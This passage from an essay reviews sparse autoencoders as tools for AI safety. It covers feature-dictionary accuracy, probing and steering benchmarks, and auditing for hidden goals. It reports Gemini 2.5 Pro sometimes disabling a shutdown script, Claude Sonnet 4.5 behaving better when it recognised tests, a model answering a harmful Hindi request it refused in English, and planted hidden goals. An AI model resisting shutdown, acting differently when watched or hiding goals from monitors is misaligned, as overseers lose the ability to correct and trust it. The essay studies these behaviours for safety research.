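Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-SAIL*, looked for SAE settings that give the most detailed latents for politics, pornography, violence and terrorism. They trained SAEs with 20,480 latents on a layer of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. They also assembled 10,000 pairs of queries, in which one query contained a sensitive concept and the other was a version with the concept removed by a language model. They treated latents that tended to fire on the original queries but not on the altered ones as candidate safety latents.

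| Active latents per input | Reconstruction error | Safety latents found | Average description score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 366 | 0.37 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 1,160 | 0.29 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 775 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 264 | 0.38 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0 | – |

The description score is the correlation between a latent's actual activations and those that a language model predicts from its description. The SAE with the best reconstruction had no safety latents. That case is extreme, because the layer has only 2,048 dimensions and 2,000 active latents can reconstruct almost anything. But even from 200 to 1,000 active latents, the error fell by two thirds while the number of safety latents fell by more than three quarters. A developer who chose an SAE for its reconstruction would have lost most of the safety latents.

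A dictionary with more safety latents is not necessarily more accurate, because splitting and composition also increase the number of latents. The setting with the most safety latents had the lowest average description score. The training data also consisted of queries and responses on the four subjects, so these concepts were much more common than in ordinary text. A developer looking for an unanticipated danger could not prepare the data this way.

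Weng and colleagues also asked the model 50 times about the main function of each of 20 pornographic websites and recorded the activity of three latents related to adult content. For most sites, this activity matched the model's answers. For OnlyFans, the model confidently identified adult content although all three latents were barely active, so a monitor using them would have missed a concept that the model evidently had. The researchers suggest that other latents carried the information, as they would under absorption, or that the model only weakly associates the site with explicit content.

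In another case, the model refused an English request about child trafficking but gave a harmful answer to the Hindi version. The activation of one trafficking latent fell from 0.62 in English to zero in Hindi. Weng and colleagues conclude that the model did not understand the concept in Hindi. But the SAE may have missed a concept that the model represents differently in Hindi. Training a probe on Hindi examples could help distinguish these explanations. The researchers made preliminary edits to latents, but describe their evidence as mainly correlational.

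### Behaviour without a feature

Even a perfect dictionary might not be enough for enumerative safety, because the proposal depends on what critics call the strong feature hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a network's computation consists entirely of features, each with its own direction and a meaning that people can understand in isolation. If the hypothesis is true, a large enough catalogue of features would describe everything the network does.

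The critics, some of whom build SAEs, doubt that the world divides into a list of simple concepts. "Dog" could be one concept or a collection of breeds. Some variables may have a clear role in a calculation but correspond to nothing in the text. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but nobody could identify the counter from the texts on which it is active. A latent's role can also change with context. In small models, some latents indicate whether a noun is singular or plural in one grammatical task, but the texts that activate them most strongly elsewhere suggest a more specific meaning.

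Their most serious objection is that a system can behave as if it had a goal without representing the goal anywhere. The chess program AlphaZero may choose a move because a long search of possible continuations favoured it. It represents the move, but may have no internal variable for the reason. A bacterium likewise behaves in ways that help it reproduce without representing reproduction as an aim. In *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, one speaker makes a similar point about deception, which could be spread so widely through a model that no single part is deceptive.

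It is unclear how often this happens in language models. The critics accept that many concepts have explicit directions, and would be surprised to find a long tree search inside a language model's weights. Their argument therefore mostly doesn't weaken claims that something is present in a model. If a latent for a hidden goal passes causal tests, tacit goals elsewhere don't make it less real. To show that something is absent, however, an accurate list of features would be necessary but not sufficient.

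### When one good direction is enough

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, thinks safety work can proceed without a complete description of a model. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he argues for judging methods by how well they perform on concrete tasks that stand in for a safety goal. On this view, an SAE doesn't need to match the model's true ontology as long as it does better than the alternatives, and researchers should prefer a simpler method if it does as well.

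The team spent much of 2024 improving how well SAEs reconstruct activations at a given sparsity. It later concluded that this work had shown little about whether SAEs were useful, because nobody knew how much error was acceptable.

One of Nanda's examples comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but it had also become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with awareness of being evaluated from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They could find this direction without a dictionary, and simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

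The example shows that one direction can be enough to reveal a problem, but the direction has to be accurate. If it contained something related to misbehaviour as well as awareness of tests, subtracting it could have caused the misbehaviour. The researchers' colleagues at Google DeepMind consider this unlikely but important to check. The pragmatic approach therefore still needs an accurate account of the concept it uses, but not of the model's other concepts.

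Some questions about a model's aims can be answered without access to its activations. The Google DeepMind team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and warned it that asking for the next problem would lead to its shutdown. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Its written reasoning suggested that it was trying to finish the problems and could not reconcile the two instructions. When the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied.

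This is a good argument against the claim that checking a model's aims always requires translating its internal concepts. But the method works only if the written reasoning is informative and the model behaves the same way when it suspects a test. Sonnet 4.5 had not met the second condition.

### Probing and steering with known concepts

The first large comparisons of sparse autoencoders with simpler methods were discouraging. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) review two of them in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*.

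Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers on activations from Gemma 2 9B for 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used SAE latents did no better than those that used the raw activations. This remained true when examples were scarce, when one answer was much rarer than the other, and when some labels were wrong.

The Google DeepMind team had expected SAE-based classifiers to perform better on unfamiliar data, since their inputs should be closer to meaningful concepts. This prediction largely failed, and in March 2025 the team announced that it was lowering the priority of SAE research. However, Nguyen and colleagues found that SAEs can help detect personal information in text, although not when all the text was in English.

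Wu and colleagues tested detection and steering on 500 concepts in their 2025 benchmark, AxBench. Four simpler detection methods did better than the SAE, including a linear classifier and asking a language model whether the concept was present. For steering, they increased the SAE latent that best predicted a concept and asked another language model to judge whether the response mentioned the concept, answered the question and read fluently. Prompting the model to mention the concept worked better, as did fine-tuning it.

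Arad and colleagues responded that SAEs are good at steering if researchers select the right latents. A latent that fires when a concept is present does not necessarily make the model produce that concept. AxBench selected latents by their ability to detect the concept, so its results may underestimate how well the same SAEs can steer. A year earlier, Casper had asked for comparisons between SAEs and other ways of making the same change. He regarded Anthropic's steering demonstrations as proofs of concept because they did not include such comparisons.

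### Discovering unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues explain the poor results differently. Detection and steering both start with a concept the researcher has already chosen, and there are many good ways to act on a known concept. An SAE's advantage is that it can list candidate concepts when the researcher does not know what to look for.

Movva and colleagues used an SAE to find out what makes people click on news headlines. They trained it on text embeddings, selected latents that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. They used the descriptions as hypotheses, for example that headlines about a particular subject attract more readers. More of these hypotheses were statistically significant than those produced by the other methods they tried, and human judges found them more helpful.

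Lindsey and colleagues used closely related methods to study how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it" and the second in "rabbit". Before the model wrote the second line, latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active. This suggested that the model planned the rhyme in advance, and interventions supported that explanation.

Errors in the dictionary do less harm when researchers use an SAE for discovery, because they can check what they find without it. For example, if they suspect that headlines about protests attract readers, they can label the headlines directly and test the relationship, even if the latent missed some of the protest headlines. Those misses would matter more if the latent were used as a detector, because it would fail to flag headlines it was meant to find.

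The distinction between known and unknown concepts fits most of the evidence, and it leaves a clear role for inaccurate dictionaries. Peng, Movva and colleagues include safety audits among the possible uses. However, checking what a dictionary finds protects against false discoveries but not missed ones. Misses matter more in an audit than in social science, because an auditor who overlooks the one dangerous feature may approve the model, while a social scientist who overlooks one predictor still has the others.

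Peng, Movva and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have named it in advance, even if it is familiar once found, as surprise is. But the ontology identification problem is hardest when the model's concept has no familiar counterpart. A language model asked to describe a latent for such a concept might give a poor description, or a familiar one that happens to fit the examples.

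### The argument for full understanding

Some researchers still think that interpretability should aim to explain everything a network does. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) compares the pragmatic approach to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information and may leave several explanations possible. A debugger shows the program's whole state and can expose assumptions the programmer did not know they were making. Full understanding could similarly help distinguish between two hypotheses that predict the same behaviour, such as that a model is honest or that it is waiting for an opportunity to deceive.

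Gao's other argument is that a method may stop working without warning on future models if researchers don't know why it works. Knowing why would give them a better chance of predicting when it will fail. The forum post *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* adds that full understanding might provide guarantees, such as that an AI is honestly reporting its beliefs, and asks what the equivalent would be for pragmatic interpretability.

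Researchers are still far from an accurate account of a model's concepts. One strict test replaces a network's activations with values predicted from human descriptions of its features, then checks whether the network still performs as well. According to Gao, every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so researchers use weaker ones to measure progress.

In 2022, an explanation of how GPT-2 chooses the correct name in a sentence involved more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. Gao and his colleagues have since explained behaviours of similar complexity using about half a dozen channels and neurons. But they did this by training new models with sparse connections, and explanations of existing models might not become as simple. Their work also shows that full understanding doesn't require SAEs.

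One commenter replies that full understanding is unattainable because a model contains more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. Even a complete answer to a single question would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates it. The commenter sees little difference between the pragmatic approach and settling for an answer that is merely more reliable than those from other methods.

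Another commenter defends the ambitious goal by arguing that developers will train or select models using whatever signals their tools provide. A model could then change in ways that hide a problem from a simple detector without removing it. A deeper explanation might help developers correct the cause instead. This is a reason to want more than one accurate direction, but nobody has shown that a more complete dictionary would still reveal the problem after such training or selection.

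### Task results as evidence about the dictionary

Poor results on probing and steering do not show that an SAE has found the wrong features. A network might have no single feature for basketball players and represent them through a combination of features for sport, fame and personal names. A classifier trained on labelled activations can find that combination directly, so it would do better than the best single latent even if every latent in the dictionary were correct.

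A classifier that uses all the latents can also combine them, but it cannot recover information the encoder has discarded, so its failure may come from the encoder rather than the decoder directions. The steering results are even harder to connect to the dictionary, because developers train language models to follow prompts.

Good results are weak evidence for a related reason. A useful discovery may depend on a single latent. If only 1% of the latents in a dictionary of 16,000 matched true features, researchers would still have 160 to work with. Random directions can also do well on some tasks, and a dictionary with composed latents could do well on many of them. A task result favours the accurate dictionary only by the ratio

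$$\frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{accurate dictionary})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{biased dictionary})}$$

which will be close to 1 if both dictionaries would probably succeed or both would probably fail.

A more informative task would depend on the features that biased dictionaries tend to miss. In one auditing exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked colleagues who did not know the goal to find it. SAEs helped, but the auditors also had a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents, so they could succeed by using the SAE just to search for those documents.

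Researchers could make the exercise harder by planting many goals, some of which affect the model only in very rare situations, and withholding the training data from the auditors. The share of goals that the auditors found would be an estimate of $s$, the number that a claim of absence depends on. This estimate might still be too high for real models, because a goal planted by fine-tuning may be easier to find than one that develops during ordinary training.
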